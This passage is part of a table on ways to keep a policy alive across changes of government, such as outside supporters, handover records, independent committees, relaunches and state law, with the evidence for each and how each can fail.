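| Outside supporters | Nobody defends the policy | Moderate: case studies and a formal model | Auditors and companies defend rules that pay them but do not work |
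| Records, handovers and evidence statements | New leaders do not know what they are dropping | Weak: interviews and case histories | Paperwork that nobody reads |
| Long-term target with an independent committee | Each government leaves the hard work to the next | Moderate: one long-running British case | A poor measure becomes the goal, and AI lacks a good one |
| Scheduled relaunches and flexible names | Continuing a plan earns too little credit | Weak: a few suggestive examples | A new name hides real cuts |
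| State law alongside federal law | One government abandons the goal | Too early to judge | Conflicting rules, or a federal override |
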